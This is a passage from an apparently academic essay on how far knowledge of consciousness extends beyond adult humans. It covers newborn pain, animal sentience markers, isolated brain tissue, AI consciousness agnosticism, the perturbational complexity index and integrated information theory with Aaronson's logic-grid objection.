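Doubts about babies' pain were only part of the reason doctors operated this way. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* mentions their fear that opiates would weaken a baby's heart and breathing, and the review *Fetal Pain* treats that fear as the main reason they gave in the 1980s. In a survey of British and Irish paediatric anaesthetists, reported second-hand in *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, only 13 per cent thought that newborns felt no pain. Many doctors probably suspected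 that babies felt pain but considered the drugs more dangerous.

Anand and Hickey answered the argument about myelin by pointing out that adults' own pain signals travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Thin myelin only slows a signal, and signals have a shorter distance to travel in a baby. They also traced the nerve pathways from the skin to the cortex and found that the last connections form between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. Babies' behaviour also suggested more than a reflex. In one trial, 90 per cent of circumcised newborns showed changes in their sleep or alertness for more than 22 hours, compared with 16 per cent of the uncircumcised.

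The evidence that mattered most to surgeons came from a 1987 randomised trial, which found that fentanyl, an opiate doctors had feared, made the operation near the heart safer for premature babies. Anand (2019) reprints the trial's abstract in *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants*. Sixteen babies had the operation with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight of them also received fentanyl. In the eight who did not, stress hormones remained high for up to 24 hours. These babies also needed more help with breathing after surgery and had more complications.

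Research alone did not change practice. Jill Lawson campaigned publicly after her premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, considers such personal stories as important as the research findings. Gizmodo reports that in 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics declared it unethical to operate on premature babies without anaesthetics.

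None of this proved that newborns feel pain. A body can detect damage and react to it without experiencing anything. Physiologists call this detection and reaction *nociception*. Anand and Hickey say that "nociceptive activity" would strictly be the better term for what they describe, and that this activity matters to a baby's health whatever one thinks about consciousness. Later brain scans strengthened the case that newborns feel pain but did not settle it. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) found that 18 of the 20 brain regions active in adults in pain were also active in newborns. According to the Medical Research Foundation's *Transforming pain management in babies*, a baby's cortex can respond strongly even when the baby does not cry.

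*Differential maturation of the brain networks* is more sceptical about premature babies. It reports that the brain networks for the sensory and emotional sides of pain are well connected by the normal time of birth, but those for thinking about pain are not. It concludes that premature babies "are not capable of conscious appraisal". But appraising pain involves more than feeling it. A recurrent processing theorist, who holds that feedback within the sensory areas is enough for consciousness, could accept all the study's measurements and still believe that these babies feel pain.

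### Fish, crabs and insects

Animals cannot tell us what an injury felt like, so researchers look for *markers*, observable features that are evidence of experience but not proof. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Do Fishes Have Nociceptors?*, injected bee venom or acid into the lips of trout. The fish rocked from side to side and took much longer to start feeding again than fish injected with salt water, and those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain Experience in Hermit Crabs?*, gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave if the shell was of a kind they liked less. A reflex should not depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seem to have weighed escaping the shock against keeping a good shell.

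The philosopher Jonathan Birch led a review for the British government, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), which covered more than 300 studies. Cephalopods include octopuses and squid, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch's team looked for eight markers of sentience. Four concern the body: receptors for damage, brain regions that combine information, connections between the two, and responses that painkillers or anaesthetics alter. The other four concern behaviour: trading off harm against reward, protecting an injury flexibly, learning to avoid harm, and seeking out painkillers when injured. The team had high confidence that octopuses meet seven of the eight and that true crabs meet five. Some shrimps scored poorly, partly because few people had studied them. Parliament included both groups in the Animal Welfare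 (Sentience) Act 2022.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in 2024, goes further. Its signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The declaration records the opinion of people who chose to sign it and adds no new evidence. A realistic possibility may also be well below an even chance.

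The neuroscientist Brian Key rejects even the case for fish. In *Why Fish Do Not Feel Pain* (2016), he argues that human pain depends on the cortex and that fish have no structure capable of the same function. His opponents reply that another structure may perform it in fish. This is the Specificity Problem again, since human brains alone cannot show whether pain requires a cortex or mammals merely happen to produce it there. The markers also have a weakness, because a single unconscious system for avoiding damage could produce several of the eight, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. They are a reason to take consciousness in crabs seriously, but nobody has confirmed that earlier judgments about crabs were wrong, as the man in the scanner did for earlier judgments about him.

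### Brain tissue with no way out

Some living brain tissue has no means of behaving. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with a *hemispherotomy*, cutting the connections between a diseased half of the cortex, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The child wakes up and talks using the other half, but she cannot report anything that happens in the disconnected half. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in 2020 whether such tissue might be an "island of awareness", with experiences that neither come from the outside world nor affect it.

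All three took part in the first EEG study of the question in patients who were awake. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings from ten children before and after surgery. After surgery, large slow waves dominated the isolated cortex. The balance between slow and fast activity there matched deep dreamless sleep, deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state, while the connected side showed a waking pattern. The team provisionally concluded that awareness in the isolated cortex was absent or reduced.

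Brain scans had given more reason to think that an isolated half of the brain might be conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found organised activity in the isolated halves of two children's brains. A computer classifier matched this activity most closely to that of minimally conscious patients. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) looked for the *default-mode network*, a set of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. They scanned 26 patients, but only eight had an isolated half intact enough to analyse. In those eight, activity in these regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people, although its usual tendency to move opposite to activity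 in other regions was weaker.

The fMRI and EEG findings are compatible. Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in coma and deep sleep. The EEG evidence against awareness is therefore stronger than the fMRI evidence for it. The EEG evidence isn't conclusive, because people sometimes report experiences from deep sleep and sedation, when slow waves are also present. Researchers also learned to interpret these recordings by studying people who could wake up and describe their experiences, which an isolated hemisphere cannot do.

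Brain *organoids*, small clumps of neural tissue that scientists grow from human stem cells, raise a similar question, with even less evidence to answer it. *Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids Model Early Human Brain Network Development* (Trujillo, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports that organoids developed electrical rhythms that shared some features with the EEG of premature babies. But unlike an isolated hemisphere, which once belonged to a child who saw and felt with it, an organoid has never had a body or senses. It also lacks most of the structures of a brain, so the similar rhythms are weak evidence that it feels anything.

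### From silent patients to silent stars

When a being has a nervous system like ours, its failure to respond is weak evidence that it has no experience. Paralysis, injury or immaturity can explain the failure just as well, and the being's brain and history give separate reasons to expect experience. This argument is strongest for adult patients, good for babies, and weaker for crabs and insects, whose nervous systems differ more from ours.

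The cases in this section do not show that people are probably wrong to deny that stars are conscious. People picked these cases because the original judgement came to look mistaken. Nobody keeps a matching list of correct denials, such as every stone rightly thought unconscious, so the cases give no general error rate. Every being in them is also an animal with a nervous system, or tissue from one. A star's silence needs no special explanation such as paralysis, and nothing in its structure resembles the brains that gave researchers a reason to look again.

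The same history is not evidence against consciousness in stars either. Researchers found the mistakes about patients by comparing the patients with healthy volunteers who had done the same task in the same scanner. No one can make that comparison for a nation or a star, so it could not have revealed a mistake about either one.

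## How far does knowledge of human consciousness reach beyond humans?

A snail cannot tell us whether it feels anything, so we can only draw conclusions about its experience by extrapolating from humans. Schwitzgebel explains why such extrapolations are hard to justify in *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025). A universal theory, in his sense, would apply to all animals, all possible AI systems and all possible aliens as well as to us. He thinks we are far from having one, because we rely on introspection, we cannot separate the possible causes of consciousness, and nearly all our evidence comes from one species.

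### What people can report

People learn about their own experiences by introspection, which means attending to what they feel or perceive. Introspection is reliable about a bad headache but much less reliable about whether a person feels her shoes all day or only when she thinks about them. If she checks, she will feel them, but the checking may have produced the feeling. In *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, Schwitzgebel (2020) compares concluding that she feels them all day to believing that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door.

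Whether people constantly feel their shoes, even when they aren't attending to them, affects what we should think about simpler animals. If they do, experience may need little mental sophistication, and a snail might have experiences too. If they don't, then humans respond to a great deal that they never experience, and a snail might go through its whole life without experiencing anything.

Researchers usually classify a state as conscious because somebody reports it, which also biases their sample by leaving out any experience that people cannot report. In 2007, Block called the resulting problem the "methodological puzzle" of consciousness research. Suppose that part of a person's visual system represents a face that she cannot report seeing. To find out whether she experiences it, researchers might look for the brain processes present in clear cases of experience. But the clear cases are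 ones that people reported, so those processes include the ones used for reporting. To decide whether the reporting processes are part of consciousness, researchers would need to know already whether unreportable states can be conscious, which is what they set out to discover.

This selection effect favours some theories over others. According to global workspace and higher-order theories, people can normally report their experiences. Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory more readily allow for experiences that nobody could report, and it is hard to see how evidence based on reports could support that part of either theory.

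Beings that can introspect may also be an unrepresentative minority of conscious beings. For example, every adult human might have a sense of being the subject of her experiences, while most conscious animals have none. But we cannot do without introspection altogether, because, as Schwitzgebel points out, we would then have no reason to say that we experience colours but not our blood pressure.

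His second problem is that the possible causes of consciousness tend to occur together. A person may almost always represent herself as having the information that enters her global workspace. If so, global workspace theory and higher-order theory will make nearly the same predictions about her, and defenders of each can explain away the few exceptions. It is also hard to separate the stage of brain processing that produces an experience from the stages just before and after it.

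### Why human experiments cannot choose between some hypotheses

Suppose that researchers overcame both of these problems and found that a human being is conscious exactly when some feature X is present. X might be a global workspace. Schwitzgebel observes that everyone they studied would also have other features, A, B, C and D, and would lack still others, E, F, G and H. For illustration, let B be a metabolism and E be silicon circuitry. Strictly, the researchers would have found only this:

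*Among beings that have A, B, C and D and lack E, F, G and H, a being is conscious if and only if it has X.*

Several hypotheses about X would fit that finding equally well:

| Hypothesis | Human with X | Being with X but without B | Being with X and also E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is enough | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| X is enough only with B | Conscious | Not conscious | Conscious |
| X is enough only without E | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |

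The last two columns each vary one feature and hold the rest at their human values. Call the first two hypotheses H₁ and H₂, and let D be all the data from humans. By Bayes' rule,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

Both hypotheses make the same predictions for humans, so the fraction in the first square brackets is 1. Someone who thought H₁ twice as likely as H₂ before the experiments should still think so afterwards, no matter how many humans the researchers test.

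There are 2⁸, or 256, such hypotheses, because each of the eight background conditions (having A, lacking E and so on) either is or is not necessary in addition to X. All 256 imply that every human with X is conscious. If a being with X fails just one condition, half of the hypotheses imply that it is conscious and half imply that it isn't. If it fails all eight, only one hypothesis implies that it is conscious. These counts are not probabilities, because some hypotheses are far more plausible than others.

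A condition shared by every human subject isn't necessarily relevant to consciousness. All of them have lived near the Earth's surface, yet nobody concludes that astronauts might lose consciousness on Mars. Scientists always generalise beyond their samples, and they reasonably prefer hypotheses without unnecessary conditions. But physicists can usually test whether a condition matters by varying it, or explain why it should make no difference. Researchers can do neither for metabolism. Anyone deciding whether to extend X from humans to machines therefore relies on a prior judgement about whether metabolism matters, and the human data don't support either answer.

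### A being like us only on the outside

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) raises the difficulty for a *superficial functional isomorph*, a being that matches us in its outward functions but not in its physical make-up. Its states cause one another, and cause its behaviour, in all the ways that common sense recognises. For example, damage leads to distress, and distress leads to complaints and efforts to escape. Block's best-known example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, which Pautz and Stoljar include in *Introduction*, a chapter on Block's philosophy. The match is superficial because Data's brain may work quite differently from ours in ways that common sense does not cover.

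The problem arises for people who accept two popular views, *phenomenal realism* and naturalism. Phenomenal realism holds that consciousness is real and can't be defined by its function, so a complete description of what a being does may leave open whether it is conscious. Naturalism, as Block defines it, is the default assumption that consciousness has a physical nature. Someone who holds both views should expect there to be a physical fact about whether Data is conscious. But she has no grounds for deciding either way, because Data has our outward functions without our tissue, and humans always have both.

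In *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, Balog imagines that whenever humans are in pain, they are in a neural state N, which in humans always occurs together with two functional states, F₁ and F₂. Only humans can be in N, humans and fish can be in F₁, and humans, fish and robots can be in F₂. If pain is N, only humans feel it. If pain is F₁, fish feel it too, and if it is F₂, robots do as well. Brain research could establish that all three states accompany human pain without showing which of them is pain.

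This problem is narrower than general scepticism about other minds, since Block takes it for granted that humans and bats are conscious and that rocks and laptops are not. One can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the two views. If pain is by definition whatever plays the role of pain, then Data feels pain, and there is nothing further to find out. But this means accepting that a description of what pain does leaves nothing out, which many people find incredible. A materialist who doesn't accept that need not agree with Schwitzgebel that the eloquent Sirian supersquid is conscious. She can say that whether it is conscious depends on some physical fact, and that she doesn't know which one.

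### McClelland's epistemic wall

McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that we should take no view in such cases. He starts from a principle he calls Evidentialism, which says that we should attribute consciousness to an AI system, or deny it, only on scientific evidence. He then imagines a "Challenger-AI", which works on the same principles as existing AI but has every feature that would be strong evidence of consciousness in an animal.

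His first premise is that we have no "deep explanation" of consciousness, meaning a solution to the hard problem. His second is that without one, we cannot justify a verdict on the Challenger-AI. Research on humans may show that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. But we cannot tell from studies of living things whether broadcasting is sufficient on its own or only part of how living things become conscious. McClelland calls this limit an "epistemic wall".

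He applies the same argument to people who deny that machines could be conscious. Biological processes don't explain why anything is felt any better than computations do, so a lack of support for functionalism does not support biological naturalism. Thought experiments do not help either. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job, and finds it implausible that her experience would disappear along the way. But if function were not enough for consciousness, her experience would disappear and she would still say she was conscious, because the chips would preserve everything that controls her speech.

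McClelland distinguishes agnosticism from uncertainty. Someone who thinks a machine is probably not conscious is uncertain but still takes a position. McClelland thinks the evidence does not support even a cautious position. He does not claim the question is unanswerable in principle, since many scientific questions seemed unanswerable until somebody answered them.

McClelland, though agnostic about some cases, thinks we can be confident that chimpanzees are conscious, because what we know about humans allows cautious inferences about other organisms. He quotes Shevlin, who reasons that humans and other animals share much of their mental architecture, so if an ability depends on consciousness in us, it plausibly does in an animal that exercises it in a similar way. McClelland also thinks it reasonable to deny that the language models of 2024 are conscious, because their training explains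 their talk of feelings.

This is a good reason to trust inferences about chimpanzees, but it does not justify a sharp line between organisms and everything else. All human subjects have both a metabolism and a cortex, so human data alone can no more show that a cortex is unnecessary for consciousness than that a metabolism is. The inference depends on how much a candidate shares with us. A chimpanzee shares nearly everything relevant, an octopus much less, and a willow has no neurons, though it is as much an organism as we are. McClelland mentions the neuroscientist Megan Peters, who thinks the justification weakens gradually as candidates become less like humans. Her view fits his own reason better than a sharp line does, though on her view we can still say very little about a Challenger-AI or a star.

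Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, goes further than McClelland. He argues that science can never settle whether a machine, an animal or a dish of neurons is conscious, because scientific findings have to be available to any observer and an experience is available only to its subject. But people can have evidence about something they cannot observe directly. His doctors had excellent evidence that the man who answered questions from inside a scanner was conscious, even though they did not share his experiences. Love's argument would be stronger if he explained why that kind of evidence should count for patients but not at all for chimpanzees.

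### What a score on a consciousness test means

*A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI), which shows what extending a test involves in practice. PCI is based on the idea that a conscious brain works as a whole while its parts do different things.

To compute it, researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a brief pulse into the cortex. Electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a computer model estimates which parts of the cortex it came from. The researchers then make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse produced statistically significant activity and 0 elsewhere. Finally, they use a method related to file compression, the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, to count the distinct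 patterns needed to rebuild the table. With c patterns and L entries, the index is

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H),

where H measures how evenly the entries divide between ones and zeros. The formula compares the table with a random one of the same size and the same proportion of ones. If the response stays close to the coil, or spreads everywhere in the same form, the table is repetitive and the score is low. A high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied.

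According to a summary by the Université de Liège, scores range from 0 to about 0.7, with a dividing line at 0.3. People who were awake scored above the line, while those in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia scored below it. Among the brain-injured patients of Casali and colleagues, those who were clearly unconscious scored between 0.19 and 0.31, and those in a minimally conscious state scored between 0.32 and 0.49. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but almost completely paralysed, scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Only 0.01 separates the highest unconscious score from the lowest minimally conscious one, so a small measurement error could put a patient in the wrong group.

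Researchers cannot validate a test of consciousness on unresponsive patients, because they would need to know already which patients were conscious. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) describes an index that researchers first tested on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could confirm whether they had been conscious. The researchers then applied it to patients who couldn't. People who take enough ketamine stop responding but often describe vivid experiences afterwards. Their scores stay high, which suggests that the index does not simply measure responsiveness.

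The validation is good, but it relies on people's reports, which leave out experiences they have forgotten. If a sleeper wakes and says that she experienced nothing, researchers classify her as unconscious. But some of the anaesthetised patients who could still move one hand squeezed it to signal that they were in pain, and later remembered nothing. If the benchmark counted people who had forgotten their experiences as unconscious, its dividing line may separate remembered experience from everything else.

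The researchers would have to redesign the test for an octopus, which has no cortex and has most of its neurons in its arms. They would have to choose where to send the pulse, how large an area each row of the table should cover and how finely to divide the time, and each choice would change the score. They could compare awake octopuses with anaesthetised ones, but no octopus could confirm that the first group had experiences and the second did not. A score of 0.45 would show that an octopus's nervous system responded to a pulse in a complex way. This would be some evidence of consciousness, since octopuses have neurons and behave flexibly, but the human dividing line would not apply.

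A machine's score would be even weaker evidence about consciousness. For example, a cryptographic hash function is a program that converts any file into a short string of ones and zeros. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of the string, in a pattern that looks random but is the same every time. A table of those changes would hardly compress, so a version of PCI for software would give the hash function a very high score. Few people would conclude that the program had experiences. A low score would not be evidence that a machine lacked consciousness either, because researchers learned what a low score means by studying human brains.

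### The garden snail

The brown garden snail falls between the candidates discussed so far, which have been either very like us or very unlike us. Schwitzgebel reports that its central nervous system has about 60,000 neurons, mostly in a ring of clusters around its gullet, compared with about 250,000 in an ant. The snail has about 250,000 more neurons outside its central nervous system, mainly in its upper tentacles.

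Snails do a surprising amount with this equipment. They seek higher ground when surrounded by water, and they weigh food against sex according to how hungry they are. If a snail learns to associate the smell of apple with the smell of pear, and then finds pear paired with tasty carrot, it will also respond more eagerly to apple. Courtship takes hours and includes firing a chalky dart into the partner's skin.

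Schwitzgebel's case for thinking that snails are conscious starts from dogs, which most people think have rich sensory experiences. This suggests that simpler animals have simpler experiences, and the same reasoning leads from dogs to mice, then to toads and bees. Anyone who stops before snails must accept one of two unattractive claims, either that experience suddenly disappears between two similar species or that some animals sense their surroundings in great detail but experience almost none of it.

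Complex sensing may not require any experience, however, in which case a snail's sensing wouldn't show that it is conscious. A person in dreamless sleep shifts to get comfortable, though many people think she experiences nothing. The human gut contains about half a billion neurons, more than 8,000 times as many as the snail's central nervous system, and can keep working even when cut off from the brain, yet it isn't obvious that the gut feels anything. Perhaps experience also requires some awareness of oneself as having it, as higher-order theorists think, and a snail probably lacks that awareness.

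A third possibility is that the question of whether snails are conscious has no yes-or-no answer, either because "conscious" is a defective concept or because snails are a borderline case, if such cases are possible. A creature with even a little experience is conscious, so it is not a borderline case.

Global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory do not settle which of these answers is right, because each can imply a "yes" or a "no" for the snail, depending on how strictly one reads it. A snail might have a global workspace, since information travels widely through its nervous system and helps it to act as a unit. But its workspace, if it is one, is tiny and lacks much of what ours has, and research on humans does not show how many of those features a workspace needs. Recurrent processing theory has the same problem, because snails have feedback loops that resemble the human ones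 in some ways and not in others.

A stricter theory would help only if we had reason to accept it. The biologists Zohar Bronfman, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a form of flexible, open-ended learning as the sign of consciousness. They credit insects with it but not the sea hare, a marine relative of the snail. Schwitzgebel objects that someone who already suspects snails are conscious has no reason to require so much learning. People usually reject panpsychism because they can't believe protons are conscious, and very demanding theories because they can't believe dogs aren't. Because they choose a theory to fit their beliefs about which things are conscious, the theory can't independently support those beliefs.

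Experiments may not end the disagreement. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, argues that an experiment that could decide between theories will usually involve a case where people doubt whether consciousness is present. Each side can then reasonably use its own theory to interpret the result. If a later generation of researchers did agree on one theory, it might be only because they had trained together and read the same journals.

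### Can markers do better than theories?

Birch recommends a *theory-light* approach, in which researchers look for markers of consciousness without first choosing a theory. His team used this approach in its review of octopuses and crabs. McClelland replies that a marker is only as good as the evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from organisms. This is a good objection to using the markers on machines, but a weaker one to using them on animals.

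A more ambitious version of the approach treats consciousness as a *natural kind*, a real grouping whose members share many properties because of a common cause. McKilliam compares this approach to how people learned to measure temperature. People once judged heat only by touch. They noticed that the warmer something felt, the more it made a liquid expand, and inferred that one property caused both. They could then build thermometers, measure things too hot to touch, and correct their sense of touch when it disagreed with a normally reliable instrument.

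The study of consciousness starts from what people report. People who report seeing something can usually also override an automatic response that it has primed, combine it with information from other senses, and quickly notice when a pattern they have learned stops holding. McKilliam thinks that if fish had some of these abilities, and lost them when a second image was flashed straight after the first, as humans do, this would be compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that gives rise to experience in us. In 2024, Tim Bayne and colleagues, including Marcello Massimini, who helped to develop PCI, argued for extending tests beyond humans in this way, starting from clear cases.

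The method can also correct people's reports. People who say they have mental images usually show physical effects of them, such as changes in pupil size. If someone reported vivid images but showed none of these effects, researchers would have a reason to doubt the report. The method therefore reduces the reliance on introspection that worries Schwitzgebel, but does not eliminate it.

But McKilliam doubts that the markers of consciousness form a single cluster. Information might be widely available in the brain, monitored by the subject or merely processed by the senses, and each of these could have its own set of markers. People with blindsight, for example, have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there more accurately than chance. Someone who trusts their reports will think this vision is unconscious, while someone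 who gives more weight to their performance may think, as the philosopher Ian Phillips does, that they see dimly and are reluctant to say so.

McKilliam compares the danger to a feature of Newton's method, a way of solving equations by improving a guess. To solve f(x) = 0, one starts with a guess xₙ and calculates a better one:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ) / f′(xₙ),

where f′(xₙ) is the slope of the curve at xₙ. The equation x² − 4 = 0 has two solutions, 2 and −2. Starting from 1, the method gives 2.5, then 2.05, then about 2.0006. Starting from −1, it gives the same numbers with a minus sign. Further steps make both answers more precise but bring them no closer together. In the same way, researchers who start from reports may settle on self-monitoring as the mark of consciousness, while those who start from performance may settle on sensory processing. The first group would probably exclude the snail,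 and the second might include it.

Consciousness also can't be compared directly across species the way temperature was across materials. People could touch wood, water and iron, so from the start they could check that the same property made all of them feel warm. Nobody can introspect as a member of another species, so researchers who extend the markers to fish rely on shared ancestry and similar nervous systems instead.

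The natural-kind method is therefore most useful for mammals and birds, and can give real evidence about fish. It is weaker for octopuses and insects, whose brains evolved largely separately from ours, and very weak for snails, which may have too few of the relevant abilities to test. Engineers could build a machine with the whole cluster of abilities, but they might produce each one separately, without the common cause that makes the cluster informative in humans. Before applying the method to a star, researchers would have to define what counts as a star seeing an image or overriding a response.

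## Can a system's physical structure show whether it is conscious?

Researchers can look for flexible learning or overridden reflexes only in things that behave roughly as animals do. A theory that defined consciousness by how a system's parts affect one another could also apply to stars and circuits, because their parts affect one another too. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has been developing since the early 2000s, is the most explicit attempt at such a theory. Unusually, it offers a calculation that should, in principle, apply to any physical system.

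### From experience to physics

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience and derives what a physical system would have to be like to account for it, whereas most theories of consciousness start with a search for what accompanies experience in the brain. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with the existence of experience, which nobody can doubt because doubting is itself an experience. They then list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, called *axioms*, and match each with a physical requirement, called a *postulate*.

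| Axiom | What it claims about an experience | Matching physical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The system affects itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | The system's state picks out a specific cause and effect within the system |
| Integration | It is a single whole | No division into separate parts preserves what the system does to itself |
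| Exclusion | It has definite borders | One definite set of parts counts, no more and no fewer |
| Composition | It has a structure | Groups of parts have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

For example, a woman who wakes in a white bedroom sees the wall, the bed and her own body as one scene, not as separate left and right halves. The scene includes what is in front of her but not the wall behind her head.

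Albantakis and colleagues hold that these requirements are necessary for consciousness, because nobody can conceive of an experience without the five properties. They also hold that the requirements are sufficient, because we can conceive of experiences that lack a sense of self, space or passing time. None of these is therefore essential to experience, so a conscious system needs no further physical property to account for them.

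The argument for sufficiency is weak. The axioms describe what experiences are like, but having an experience might also require something that isn't a feature of the experience. For example, people lose consciousness within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, but having a blood supply isn't part of what any experience feels like. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an inference to a good explanation, and they don't claim to have proved the postulates. They also acknowledge that IIT could be wrong if this inference is unsound.

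### Two pairs of switches

Phi measures integration. The idea can be shown with a simpler calculation than the one IIT 4.0 uses. Two switches, A and B, are each on or off and update once a second, so the pair has four possible states. If all four are equally likely, learning which one the pair was in a second ago gives log₂4 = 2 bits of information.

Suppose first that each switch copies the other. If A is now on and B is off, then a second ago A was off and B was on. The present state of the pair fixes its past state completely, which is worth 2 bits. Now separate the switches by replacing the signal between them with random noise. A's present state depends only on the noise, so it fixes nothing about A's past, and the same is true of B. Phi is the difference between what the whole fixes and what the separated parts fix:

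phi = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

Now suppose instead that each switch copies itself. The present state of the pair again fixes 2 bits about its past. But separating the switches changes nothing, because neither depended on the other, and each still fixes 1 bit about its own past:

phi = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits.

The two pairs have the same number of parts and retain the same amount of information about their past. Only the first pair is integrated, entirely because of how its parts are wired.

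IIT 4.0 measures instead how strongly a system's present state selects a particular cause and a particular effect. For a present state s and a possible next state s′, the measure on the effect side is

p(s′ | s) × log₂[p(s′ | s) / p(s′)],

where p(s′ | s) is the probability that s leads to s′, and p(s′) is the average probability of s′ over all possible starting states. For switches that copy each other perfectly, this is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2. If noise meant that the correct next state came up only half the time, it would be ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 0.5, so unreliable parts lower the result sharply. The full calculation then finds the division that makes the least difference to the system and takes the smaller of the results for causes and effects.

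Phi determines whether a set of parts forms a conscious unit. A second quantity, written with a capital letter (Φ), adds up the integration of all the causes and effects inside that unit, and is meant to measure how much experience the unit has. A set of parts can form a unit and still have a low Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six parts, each copying the one before it, which forms a single unit with a Φ of only 7.65. Six parts with more varied cross-connections have a Φ of 6,747.

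### Only the maximum counts

If the cortex has a high phi, the cortex minus one neuron probably does too. If both were conscious, a single head would contain a vast number of nearly identical minds. The *exclusion rule* prevents this by counting only the set with the highest phi as conscious when sets of parts overlap. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, units A and B together have a phi of 0.17, all three units have 0.13, and A alone has 0.06. Under this rule, the pair is conscious, but the trio and A alone are not.

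The rule also applies to groups. If a nation has a lower phi than the brains of its citizens, only the citizens are conscious. But Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out that if the members of a group communicated so intensely that the group's phi exceeded theirs, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious.

Suppose each member has a phi of 10 and the group has a phi of 9.9. A few more messages raise the group's phi to 10.1. Each member's brain works almost exactly as before and she goes on chatting, but she no longer feels anything. This is hard to believe, and it fits badly with the axiom that an experience exists for the one who has it, since whether she has any experience depends on how her phi compares with the group's. Albantakis and colleagues justify the comparison by a further principle, that "what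 exists is what exists the most". We might learn through introspection that an experience has definite borders, but we do not learn this principle that way.

### Aaronson's grid

In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what else would have a high phi in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He used an earlier definition of phi. To calculate it, one divides a system into two parts, feeds random inputs to one part, and measures how much the outputs of the other vary. One then repeats this in the other direction, adds the two results, and searches for the division that gives the lowest total after adjusting for the size of the parts.

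Aaronson applied this to a calculation like those that protect CDs and DVDs from errors. It treats a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and works out the polynomial's value at n different points. Changing one coefficient changes nearly every value, so however one divides the list, each half depends heavily on the other. The original definition of phi did not give a unique answer for this calculation, so Aaronson altered the calculation slightly. He then found that phi was half of all the information in the system, which means it grows in proportion to n. At about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thought existing computers could handle, phi would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, even though the system only re-encodes data.

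Aaronson argued that networks can integrate information well even if each logic gate has only about three connections. This addresses the possible objection that a real circuit could not connect everything to everything. One example is a suitable network of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

Tononi answered within days in a fourteen-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious, and added that it needed no special wiring, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. Aaronson estimates that the phi of a grid of n gates grows roughly as √n. Splitting a square grid in half means cutting about as many connections as there are gates along one side, so a grid with four times as many gates has about twice the phi. A single line of gates can be split by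 cutting one connection, so its phi stays small however long it is. By IIT's measure, then, a large enough grid would have a higher phi than a human brain, while a line of the same gates would have a far lower one.

### Can intuition veto a theory?

Aaronson thinks this result refutes IIT. Tononi replied that people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth, and that facts, not common sense, should decide between theories. But nobody can observe whether a grid is conscious. Aaronson therefore argues that we have to start from clear cases, because they settle what we mean by "consciousness". If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would conclude that it did not measure temperature. Similarly, he thinks a theory that makes a grid of logic gates more conscious than a person must be about something other than consciousness.

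The comparison with temperature does not fully support his argument. People could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice, but no one has observed from the inside that a logic grid lacks experience. We can also explain what "consciousness" means without using grids or toasters as examples of unconscious things. Schwitzgebel's examples, such as growing fingernails and a masked picture, all concern what happens in a person. The intuition about the grid is also poor evidence, because a grid, like a star, would seem unconscious to us whether or not it was.

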